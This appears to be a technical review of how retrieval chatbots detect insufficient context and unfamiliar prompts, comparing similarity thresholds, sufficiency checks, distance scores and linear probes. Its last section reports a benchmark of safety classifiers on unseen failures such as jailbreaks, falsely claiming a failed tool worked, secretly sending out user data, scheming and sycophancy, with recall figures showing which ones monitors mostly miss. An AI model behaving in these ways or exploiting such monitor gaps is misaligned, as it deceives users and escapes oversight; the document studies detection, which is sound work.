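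Given one worked example, Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels of whether a text was sufficient to answer a question in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Joren and colleagues then used it to sort questions from three datasets by whether their text was sufficient. The models they tested were right more often when the text was sufficient, but their other responses were usually wrong answers rather than abstentions. When the text was insufficient, they abstained more often but also made up more answers. The stronger models still answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly, because they had learned the answer in training, could fill a gap in the text, or had a good chance of guessing a yes-or-no question. A bank that declines to answer whenever the text is insufficient therefore loses some correct answers, although it may well prefer that to giving answers it can't trace to a document.

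Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But part of the drop is desirable, because the retrieved text answered many of the questions.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) isolates the questions that a system should decline. Its collection is the Minecraft wiki as of 31 March 2025, and its 300 unanswerable questions concern things the wiki documented later. One is how many armor points copper horse armor gives. The search finds pages that list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which are on topic but don't contain the answer. Retrieving such pages evidently helps models decline. Averaged over 40 configurations of 27 models, the share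 of these questions on which the model responded that it lacked the answer rose from 17.1% without retrieval to 56.4% with five retrieved chunks.

By contrast, when the models could request up to two further searches, the abstention rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions barely changed (68.5% to 69.3%). One model first abstained on a question about a Sulfur Cube, then searched again, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. Retrieving ten chunks instead of five also reduced abstention.

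Telling the chatbot to abstain is therefore not enough. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 models, with 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient text, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient text. *DeclineCraft* found no significant link between correct abstention and either model size or release date, though larger current models may do better.

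### Why similarity can look better than it is

*Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) shows that faulty labels can make a retrieval score appear to detect insufficient text quite well in some tests. Researchers commonly label retrieved text insufficient if it includes none of the passages that the dataset's makers marked as relevant, but other passages often contain the answer. For a question about why glucose meters don't detect other sugars, one retrieved document explains that the meter's enzyme is specific to glucose. The dataset marks this document as irrelevant, so a system gets credit for refusing to answer.

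This shortcut performs worse with stronger retrievers. According to the main judge, a language model, the answer appeared in 28% of the supposedly insufficient texts from the weakest of four retrievers and 72% of those from the strongest.

The choice of labels changed which detector performed best. With a standard keyword search and the shortcut labels, the top retrieval score had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best language model that read the text and judged whether it could answer. With labels based on content, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.74, and the retrieval score, adjusted for subject area, was 0.17 lower. The shortcut label records whether the search found a particular passage, so the retrieval score naturally predicts it. A good AUROC for a similarity threshold therefore means little until someone has checked how the study labeled texts as insufficient.

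### A distance gate and a sufficiency check

The bank needs two checks because a query can be outside the collection or on a covered subject with a detail missing. They fit together as follows:

1. Score several hundred real questions that the collection answers, and choose a similarity threshold that nearly all of them pass, say 98%.
2. If a new question falls below the threshold, tell the customer that the documents don't cover the subject, or pass the question to staff.
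3. Otherwise, check whether the retrieved text contains the answer.
4. If it doesn't, add the chunks next to those already retrieved or search a little deeper, and check again.
5. Let the chatbot answer if the text is sufficient. If it still isn't, decline and name what is missing.

The threshold in step 1 should be loose because each stage loses some answerable questions. If the search finds sufficient text for 85% of answerable questions, the gate passes 98% of those, and the second check passes 90%, then about 75% get through, assuming the errors are independent. A strict gate would reject more questions like the one that only passage C can answer, and it wouldn't catch questions about a missing date.

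The answer in step 5 can be partial. For the savings question, the assistant could give the new rate and say that it doesn't have the start date. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, notes that most benchmarks treat abstention as yes-or-no, and adds a category for hedged answers.

For step 3, the bank can ask a capable language model whether the text is sufficient. A cheaper option is RINSE, a scorer built by Chen and colleagues. It adds up three signals: whether the passages cover each part of the question, whether any passage contains something that looks like an answer, and whether a probe trained on labelled examples predicts, from a small model's hidden state, that the passages together are enough. Given two versions of a case, only one of which had sufficient text, RINSE ranked that version higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six datasets. GPT-6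 Luna, asked directly, scored lower at 78.4%, partly because its yes-or-no answers often tied. A method that scores relevance reached 72.1%.

RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question, so the bank could also run it on every question and skip the distance gate. The gate would still be useful for showing whether the bank needs to write a new document on an uncovered subject or add a missing detail to an existing one.

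The sufficiency check is unreliable. As a filter in front of the 12 models, RINSE reduced the share of insufficient cases they answered from 63.6% to 51.1%, but it also reduced the share of sufficient cases they answered from 86.1% to 78.3%. Joren and colleagues did better than either signal alone would suggest by combining a sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of being correct. On one dataset, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B's answers by more than ten points at the strictest settings, compared with using the model's confidence alone. On another, it made no difference. Google Research's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* recommends checking sufficiency before generation, retrieving more or re-ranking, and using an adjustable abstention threshold.

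A large language model can also serve as the distance gate, but it is slow. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a small classifier on 150 COVID-19 questions and 150 messages from 4chan. GPT-4o accepted 126 of the questions and rejected 89 of the messages. The classifier accepted 134 and rejected only 48, but it took about 26 microseconds per query, compared with 3.2 seconds for GPT-4o. The researchers call the overall accuracy comparable, although GPT-4o was correct on 215 of the 300 queries and the classifier on only 182.

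### When the collection changes

Adding documents never lowers a query's best similarity, because the search takes the maximum over a larger set. If the threshold stays the same, the gate can let through more questions, including some that resemble the new documents but are not answered by them. Deleting documents has the opposite effect. After any large change, the bank should score its reference questions again and drop those that the collection no longer answers. It should also remove superseded documents, because a sufficiency check will accept an old date as readily as the current one.

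Customers' interests can change too. Li and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the scores of a batch of recent questions with those of known answerable ones. For each possible score, the test compares the share of each group that falls below it, then takes the largest difference. With 50 questions in each group, it raises an alarm at the 5% level if that difference exceeds 0.27. If 14 of the 50 new questions score lower than every reference question, the difference is at least 0.28, which is enough. Consistent with this, the test detected the shift every time once common-sense questions made up 30% of the batch. Medical questions from MMLU had to make up at least 60%.

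Chunk size affects the threshold because one vector has to represent everything in the chunk. As a simple model, suppose a chunk covers $m$ unrelated topics equally and its vector is their average. Its cosine with a question on one of those topics is $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.71 for two topics and 0.32 for ten. Shorter chunks are easier to match, but they can separate a date from the rate it applies to. In a second collection that Kochergin and Konovalov studied, 21 of the 109 texts that the shortcut wrongly classified as insufficient had the answer in another chunk of a marked document. This is why step 4 adds neighbouring chunks. Short or overlapping chunks also raise the $k$-th similarity, because several of the top $k$ can come from the same page.

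Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens made it somewhat more likely to contain enough information to answer the question, while raising it to 10,000 added almost no further benefit. In *DeclineCraft*, retrieving ten chunks led to less abstention than retrieving five, so a bank has little reason to retrieve as much text as its chatbot can process.

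If the bank changes the embedding model, it has to embed all documents and reference questions again and set a new threshold, so it should keep the text of its reference questions as well as their vectors. Copying a threshold from another system is risky even when the model is the same. In an example from *SeekerGym* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, a threshold of 0.70 discards a needed passage that scores 0.697, while 0.60 lets through many loosely related ones.

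An embedding model that is better for search can be worse at flagging unfamiliar queries. Li and colleagues compared six embedding models on the medical textbooks. MedCPT, trained on biomedical searches, led to the most accurate answers but was the worst at recognising questions from outside the collection. The bank should test both abilities before switching embedding models.

### Distances between prompt and response

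Distance can also help after the chatbot has answered. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Distances-Based Hallucination Detection in LLMs with RAG*, compare the hidden states of the prompt's tokens, including the retrieved text, with those of the response's tokens. They use the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

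Here $x$ and $x'$ are states from the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are states from the response, and the function $k$ is near 1 for similar states and near 0 for very different ones. The result is large when the states within each group resemble one another more than they resemble the other group. The idea is that an invented answer will differ more from the prompt than a supported one. The states come from up to six attention heads, the parts of each layer that pass information between tokens, and these heads are selected using labelled examples.

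With Mistral 7B, the distance score detected hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.93 on SQuAD, a set of short reading-comprehension questions, but only 0.69 on longer answers to web searches and 0.60 on news summaries. The maximum entropy of the model's output, a simple measure of its uncertainty, scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.60, so the distance was clearly better only on SQuAD. The distance is also available only after the model has generated the answer, so it can't save that computation. It may miss a wrong date that the chatbot copied from an old leaflet, because a copied date stays close to the prompt.

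## When a trained probe beats a distance score

The last two methods depended on labelled examples. RINSE includes a probe, a small, usually linear classifier trained on hidden states with known labels. Oblovatny and colleagues used labels to choose their attention heads. Labels help because they show which of several thousand directions matters.

### What a known direction is worth

Suppose the vectors of answerable prompts have 4,096 independent coordinates, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The vectors of unanswerable prompts have the same distribution, shifted by three standard deviations along one direction. As before, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an answerable prompt averages 4,096. Its standard deviation is $\sqrt{8192}$, or about 90.5, because each of the 4,096 squared coordinates has variance 2.

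For an unanswerable prompt, one coordinate is $x+3$ instead of $x$. Its square is $x^2+6x+9$, which raises the mean of the sum by 9 and its variance by 36. Both sums are nearly Gaussian, so the difference between a random unanswerable prompt's score and a random answerable one's is too, with mean 9 and variance 8,192 + 8,228. AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{distance}} \approx \Phi\left(\frac{9}{\sqrt{8192+8228}}\right) = \Phi(0.07) \approx 0.53,$$

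where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard Gaussian. A probe that knows the direction reads only the shifted coordinate. The difference between the two prompts then has mean 3 and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} = \Phi\left(\frac{3}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(2.12) \approx 0.98.$$

For the distance to do as well, the shift would have to be about 17 standard deviations.

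A real probe has to learn the direction. The simplest way is to subtract the mean of $n$ answerable prompts from the mean of $n$ unanswerable ones. Each coordinate of the result has an error with variance $2/n$, and these errors add up over $d$ coordinates. They reduce a true shift of $\delta$ standard deviations to an effective one of

$$\delta_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2d/n}},$$

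and the AUROC is $\Phi(\delta_{\text{eff}}/\sqrt{2})$. For $\delta = 3$ and $d = 4{,}096$, this gives:

| Labelled prompts of each kind | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 400 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

With one example of each kind, the probe is no better than the distance score, but with a hundred it is much better. Real probes can do better than the table suggests. Kamiński and colleagues trained each probe on about 480 questions, half of them unanswerable, and the average AUROC on held-out questions from the same datasets was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. In the simple Gaussian model, a shift of about four standard deviations would be enough to explain the 0.94, while the distance score would still have an AUROC of only 0.55.

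A probe can also learn to flag bad prompts that lie closer to the reference mean than ordinary ones, as toxic messages did in Saghir's tests. A distance score wrongly ranks such prompts as less suspicious than ordinary ones.

### From two distances to a linear probe

An operator who already uses Mahalanobis distance can turn it into a probe by adding a second, labelled reference set. Let $\mu_0$ be the mean of the answerable prompts and $\mu_1$ the mean of the unanswerable ones, and suppose both groups have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The difference between the two squared distances is

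$$(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_0) - (z-\mu_1)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_1) = 2(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_0^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_0 - \mu_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_1.$$

The quadratic term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ appears in both distances and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, so the score is a linear probe with weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$. This is linear discriminant analysis, the older method behind the distance to the nearest category. In the example above, the difference is $6x-9$, where $x$ is the shifted coordinate. Each distance has a standard deviation of about 90, but almost all of that variation is shared and cancels.

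Logistic regression, the most common kind of probe, also produces a weighted sum plus a constant, but it fits the weights directly to the labels without estimating $\Sigma$. If the two groups have different covariance matrices, the quadratic term doesn't cancel, so the boundary between the groups is curved.

A cruder probe leaves out $\Sigma^{-1}$ and uses the difference of means, $\mu_1-\mu_0$, as its weights. It is usually less accurate on data like its training set but can be more accurate on other data. We extend the earlier two-dimensional example, in which familiar prompts have a variance of 4 in length and 0.25 in topic, by setting the mean of the unanswerable prompts one unit higher in both coordinates. The table gives each probe's AUROC on similar data and on new data in which the variance in topic is 4.

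| Probe | Weights for length and topic | Variance in topic 0.25 | Variance in topic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 0.25 and 4 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Difference of means | 1 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The linear discriminant gives topic a large weight because topic hardly varied in the training data. In the new data, topic varies a lot for reasons unrelated to answerability, so the large weight makes the discriminant perform worse.

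### Scoring answers with and without labels

The broadest comparison of distances with and without labels scores responses rather than prompts, so the bank could use such scores only after the model has written an answer. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets of questions, mathematics problems and texts to summarise. They measured performance with the prediction–rejection ratio, which tracks the average quality of the remaining answers as the most suspect are discarded first. A random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

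When each answer was represented by a single vector, Mahalanobis distance, relative Mahalanobis distance and a robust version mostly scored close to zero or below. They scored higher only on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and even there they did no better than the probability the model assigned to its own answer.

The improved method uses labels twice. It first keeps only the token vectors from answers judged to be good, and fits a mean and a covariance matrix to them at every layer. It then measures the distance of each token in a new answer and averages over the tokens to get one score per layer. Finally, it reduces these scores to ten principal components and fits a linear regression that predicts answer quality. Using only good answers in the first step made a large difference on some datasets, raising the ratio by 0.2 to 0.3 on medical questions (MedQUAD) and on questions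 that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

The table gives results for Llama, using the relative version of the distance. The last column is for SAPLMA, a small neural network trained directly on hidden states.

| Questions | Answer's probability, no labels | Distances with regression | Distances and probability with regression | Classifier on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 | 0.522 |
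| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 | 0.388 |
| Reading in dialogue (CoQA) | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 | 0.082 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 | 0.112 |
| School mathematics (GSM8k) | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 | 0.598 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 | 0.481 |
| Medicine (MedQUAD) | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 | 0.490 |

Labels clearly made the distances useful, but on four of these seven datasets, distances with regression still did worse than the answer's probability, which needs no labels or extra computation. The large gains came on mathematics, multiple choice and medicine. The distances alone produced most of the gain on mathematics and medicine, while on multiple choice most of it came from combining them with the answer's probability. On most datasets, 200 to 500 labelled answers gave results only slightly below those from 2,000 to 5,000.

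Vazhentsev and colleagues also trained on all but one of the datasets and tested on the one left out. On TruthfulQA, the regression that includes probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122, well below the 0.277 of probability alone. A hybrid did better. It uses the answer's probability when the distance score is low and blends the two when the distance score is high. It scored 0.283 on TruthfulQA, 0.644 on SciQ and 0.770 on MMLU, and was far ahead of probability only on MMLU.

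Useful directions can come from the model's output layer as well as from labels, because that layer already has a weight vector for every token the model can write. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses these weights to estimate how far a hidden state would have to move before another likely token became the model's first choice. The resulting score used no labels and reached about 69 out of 100 at detecting hallucinations, compared with 63 for perplexity.

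### A second class written to order

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid labelling by hand in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*. Their method, PALE, prompts a strong language model to write both truthful and false answers to the same questions. It fits one Gaussian to the vectors of the truthful answers and another to those of the false ones, keeping five directions of each. The contrastive Mahalanobis score is the distance to the false group minus the distance to the truthful one. The score isn't linear because each group has its own covariance matrix. Like Vazhentsev and colleagues' method, PALE scores a question together with its answer.

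Using both groups raised AUROC by an average of 11.7% over using truthful answers alone, which supports the idea that a second class supplies the missing direction. On all four question sets tested with a Llama model, PALE also outperformed a classifier trained directly on the same kind of data.

Its main results are less solid. With Qwen 2.5 7B, PALE beat all eleven competing methods on every question set, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84. With Llama, however, it scored 0.732 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.818 for asking the model to evaluate its own answer, and 0.579 on CoQA, compared with 0.744 for comparing several sampled answers for shared wording. Anyone who implements the score should also check its sign, because truthful answers get high values under the paper's formula, but high values are described in its text as a sign of hallucination.

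PALE's AUROC averaged 0.69 over the twelve combinations in which the training and test questions came from different sets, and 0.74 when they came from the same set. The test set mattered more than the training set. With every training set, the AUROC was at least 0.81 on TyDi QA, a multilingual collection, and at most 0.58 on CoQA.

### A direction for unanswerable questions

Probes can also judge a question before the model answers it. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) studied questions paired with a passage that may not contain the answer. They trained a logistic regression on the last-layer vector of the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable examples. They report that it could distinguish the two kinds even when the model had answered an unanswerable question, and that a probe trained on one of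 their three datasets also worked on the other two.

They also found a much simpler remedy, which was to tell Flan-T5 in the prompt that a question might have no answer. This raised its F1 score for recognising unanswerable web searches from 5.7 to 85.6 out of 100. Any probe for this task should therefore be compared with a well-worded prompt, rather than with a model that has no instruction to abstain.

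Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the logistic regression with a difference of means. They used Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and a prompt that told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer. Their procedure has four steps:

1. At each layer, and at each of the template tokens after the question, subtract the mean vector of the answerable examples from that of the unanswerable ones.
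2. Add each of these candidate directions to the model's activations on separate validation examples, and measure how much more likely the model becomes to begin its reply with "unanswerable".
3. Keep the candidate with the largest effect.
4. Score a new question by the dot product of its vector with that direction, scaled to length 1.

The winning candidates were all close to the middle of the network, for example at layer 16 of 32 in Llama. Choosing a direction by its effect on the model's behaviour, rather than its accuracy as a classifier, may make it less likely to reflect accidents of the training data. But adding the direction at full strength made the models abstain on 95.2% of answerable questions as well as 96.8% of unanswerable ones, so it seems to control how readily the models abstain in general. It may partly detect that the model is about to write "unanswerable", but it must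 also detect something else, since the score identified more unanswerable questions than the models' own replies did.

Logistic regression was slightly better on data from the same source as the training set, with an average F1 score of 86.5 for Llama and 87.8 for Gemma, compared with 83.7 and 82.4 for the direction. On unfamiliar datasets, the regression's recall (the share of unanswerable questions it flagged) fell by 30.2% on average, compared with 7.4% for the direction. The cruder probe was also more robust in the two-dimensional example.

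The 7.4% figure makes the direction look better than it is, though, because a detector can get perfect recall by flagging everything. The table shows the false positives and false negatives for the direction in Llama. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, MuSiQue has questions that require several passages to answer, and RepLiQA has questions about documents that are not on the web.

| Source of the direction | Tested on | Answerable accepted | Unanswerable caught | Answerable accepted, new threshold | Unanswerable caught, new threshold |
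|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | 92.9% | 90.5% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 16.4% | 97.9% | 77.2% | 76.7% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 99.6% | 18.5% | 87.0% | 78.1% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 28.2% | 96.0% | 29.3% | 95.8% |

With their original thresholds, the direction from SQuAD 2.0 flagged nearly every MuSiQue question, and the direction from MuSiQue flagged hardly any SQuAD questions. New thresholds corrected both problems, so the directions still ranked the questions fairly well and only the thresholds had failed to transfer. A new threshold for the direction from Natural Questions worked in Gemma but made almost no difference in Llama.

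Setting the new threshold took up to 800 labelled examples from the test domain, enough for the bank to train a new probe. Lavi and colleagues also describe recalibrating only the direction, not the logistic regression, so some of the regression's losses may also come from a bad threshold. The direction's lead was much narrower without recalibration, when it was significantly more accurate in seven of the twelve transfers for each model.

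The directions worked less well on other kinds of unanswerable questions. After recalibration, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE, a set of questions with false premises. The SelfAware result could partly reflect differences in writing style, since counting words is enough to separate its two classes. The signal was weak on CREPE, which is closer to the bank's problem with customers who ask why it abolished savings accounts.

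### What happens with a new kind of question

The usual objection to probes is that they learn the quirks of their training set and miss anything that wasn't in it. The Gaussian example shows how serious this can be. Suppose both detectors accept 95% of ordinary prompts, and a new kind of bad prompt is shifted at right angles to the direction the probe learned.

| Bad prompts | Caught by distance | Caught by an ideal probe |
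|---|---|---|
| The known kind, shifted by 3 standard deviations | 6% | 91% |
| A new kind, shifted by 3 | 6% | 5% |
| A new kind, shifted by 20 | 99% | 5% |

The probe flags the new kinds of prompts no more often than it flags ordinary ones. A distance score is a safeguard only if the new kind's activations are far from those of ordinary prompts. When the difference is subtle, both detectors can barely distinguish the new kind from ordinary prompts, so the probe's failure alone is not a reason to prefer a distance score.

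How much performance real probes lose on new data depends on how that data differs from their training data. Kamiński and colleagues trained probes on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five, using six open models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. UMWP, like SUM, consists of math problems, some with an answer and some without.

| Training and test data | Range of AUROC across models |
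|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, in either direction | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics and SQuAD 2.0, in either direction | 0.38–0.94 |
| Mathematics and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.17–0.90 |
| From SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes therefore transferred reliably when the prompts were unanswerable for the same reason. When the reason changed, results ranged from excellent to far worse than guessing, depending on the model and the datasets. The choice of layer also changed the results considerably.

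The SelfAware probe had an AUROC of about 0.995 on its own dataset but was close to useless on mathematics. Kamiński and colleagues then removed the part of each hidden state that word counts could predict, and retrained the probe. Its AUROC on SUM rose above 0.65 in three of the six models and reached 0.80 in one. So the objection is at least partly right, since the original probe had relied on the style of the questions. But the experiment also suggests that cleaner training data would make some probes transfer better. It remains unclear whether models represent "nobody knows" and "the problem lacks a number" in different directions.

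*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) found similar variation in Gemma 2. Probes trained on 2,000 SQuAD examples were right 85–90% of the time on other SQuAD questions, and also did well on short equations with an undefined variable. They did poorly on questions about the age of a person who was either a famous actor or made up, which is a version of the bank's Atlantis problem. Rewording the prompt template had little effect. But ten probes trained on different samples of the same data varied strongly in how well they transferred, even though their directions were similar. One successful transfer test is therefore weak evidence that another probe will transfer too.

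Changes that look minor to a person can hurt a probe more than obvious ones. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes for truthfulness on medical questions. The probes mostly kept working when the wording switched between formal and everyday language, but failed when the questions came from a different exam collection.

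Conversations are harder still for probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes struggle with long inputs and with conversations of several turns. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which the user reveals a task one detail at a time. Probes trained on single questions work best in the middle and late layers, but their AUROC there on these conversations was only 0.20 to 0.55 for three of the four models tested. In 74–98% of conversations, they indicated one or two turns too early that the user had given enough information. Probes trained on conversations reached about 0.93, but a classifier given only the text of the user's messages reached 0.91.

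The threshold transferred badly between datasets here too. For two of the models, a probe calibrated on the other datasets flagged 94–99% of the mathematical questions, half of which had answers, and none of the SQuAD questions. Across four models, abstaining when the probe flagged a question raised the share of questions handled correctly from 32–43% to 52–61%. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure did better, at 58–66%.

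### Distance as a check on the probe

The out-of-domain results for scoring answers were fragile. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes, including Vazhentsev and colleagues' scores, and tested them on data increasingly unlike their training sets. The table gives the average prediction–rejection ratio for Llama 3.1 8B on three short-answer datasets. The probe in the second column is SAPLMA on a middle layer, and the hybrid is Vazhentsev and colleagues' combination of relative distances and probability.

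| Training data | Probe | Distance hybrid | Answer's probability | Probe with back-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| A mix of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.08 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

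Vazhentsev and colleagues' test resembled the second row, the mildest of the four shifts. Under the larger shifts, their hybrid lost most of its value, and a simple probe on a middle layer did better. Neither performed nearly as well as the answer's probability. On long answers, where probability was no better than guessing, no method scored above 0.12 outside its training data on the same measure of factual consistency. Stacey and colleagues note that probes still worked when trained and tested on the same dataset. The hidden states therefore still contain the information, but in a different direction.

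The last column shows a better use for distance. Stacey and colleagues measure how far each example lies from the probe's training data with Mahalanobis distance, and rely more on the answer's probability as the distance grows. In the last three rows, the result is identical to using probability alone, so the probe in effect contributed nothing. Their version ranks a batch of answers together, so a live system would have to compare each new answer with stored scores instead. The method also needs a fallback that works, which it lacked for long answers.

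The bank could apply the same idea to prompts by using its probe on questions that resemble the probe's training data and sending the others to a slower check, such as asking a capable language model whether the retrieved text contains the answer.

### Choosing by labels, stability and cost

Without labelled bad prompts, the bank has to use a distance score, which may be enough for prompts from another domain and did fairly well on Du's undefined mathematics. A few dozen labels are better used to test the distance score than to train a probe. With several hundred labelled prompts of each kind, a probe is worth training, and a difference-of-means probe is a sensible first version if the bank expects its prompts to change.

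How the bank collects the labels matters as much as how many it has. It should use pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the answer exists, such as the same question with and without the paragraph that answers it, so that the probe has few stylistic clues to learn from. The bank should also train a classifier on word counts alone, using the same training and test questions. If this classifier does as well as the probe, the hidden states add nothing measurable on that data, and the bank can use the simpler classifier or collect better pairs.

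A probe suits a target that stays the same, such as whether a leaflet gives the transfer fee, even if the fee itself changes. Requests that the assistant can't handle are less stable, because customers keep thinking of new ones. To check whether a probe detects new kinds of bad prompt, the bank can leave one kind out of training and test on it, then repeat this for each kind. If the AUROC on the omitted kind is near 0.5, the probe detects only the kinds it was trained on.

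Whether one detector is enough depends on how much harm a miss does. Suppose the bank is willing to turn away 5% of ordinary customers and allows each detector to flag 2.5%. In the Gaussian example, the probe then catches 85% of the known kind, down from 91% when it uses the full 5% alone, and the distance score still catches 99% of a new kind that lies 20 standard deviations away. The second detector is hardly worth that loss if a miss leads to a wrong answer about opening hours, but it probably is if the wrong answer is about whether a fraudulent payment can still be stopped.

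## Adding a distance score to a safety classifier

A safety classifier, or guard model, has the same weakness as the bank's probe. It is usually a language model that developers fine-tune on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, and it learns to detect the kinds of harm in those examples. Suppose the bank's classifier learned from threats, scams and dangerous advice. If the payment system returns an error and the assistant tells the customer that the payment went through, the classifier will probably pass the reply because it is polite and resembles none of the labelled harms. A distance score may flag the conversation because the reference set has no failed payments, but it might also flag an honest report of a failed payment.

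### Two scores under one false-alarm budget

For a fair comparison, the classifier alone and the combination must flag the same share of ordinary conversations. The operator can split that budget between two thresholds, as in the probe example, or add the scores and set one threshold on the sum:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{class}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{dist}}(x).$$

The weight $\lambda$ also corrects for scale. Without it, Mahalanobis distances of 50 to 100 would swamp a classifier output of a few units.

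Suppose that on ordinary conversations both scores are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the operator accepts 1% false alarms. The sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, so its threshold is $2.33\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$. If a kind of harm raises the classifier's score by $a$ and the distance by $b$, the share caught is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{a+\lambda b}{\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}}-2.33\right).$$

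| Rule | Known harm (classifier +4) | New harm (distance +4) | New harm (both +2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95% | 1% | 37% |
| Sum with weight 0.5 | 89% | 30% | 64% |
| Sum with weight 1 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Separate thresholds, about 0.5% each | 92% | 92% | 49% |

Separate thresholds work better than a sum when one score is very high, but worse when both are slightly raised. They also show which detector flagged a prompt, so the bank could refuse prompts that the classifier flags and have staff review those where only the distance is high.

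### MOOD and its seven unseen failures

An existing classifier is hard to test on new kinds of harm because its training data may already include them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers for their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. One language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful they were. The resulting 85,164 labelled conversations leave out seven kinds of failure, which the researchers used for the test sets.

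The table gives recall on harmful conversations for classifiers based on Gemma 2 9B. Every threshold flags 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Test set | What the assistant does | Classifier | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Answers a disguised harmful request | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed or non-existent tool worked | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
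| Hidden tool use | Secretly uses a tool, for example to send out user data | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security flaws | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | Plans towards a hidden harmful goal before replying | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user at the expense of the truth | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into self-damaging behaviour | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
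| Average of these seven | | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
| Known kinds of harm | | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight | | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a rise in recall from 39% to 45%, which corresponds to the last row. That average includes the known kinds of harm, of which each of the four versions caught about 91%. On the seven new kinds alone, recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. Jailbreaks account for more than two fifths of that gain. The combination barely improved recall on the two tool-use sets and insecure code, so it would probably miss the bank's false report of a successful payment.

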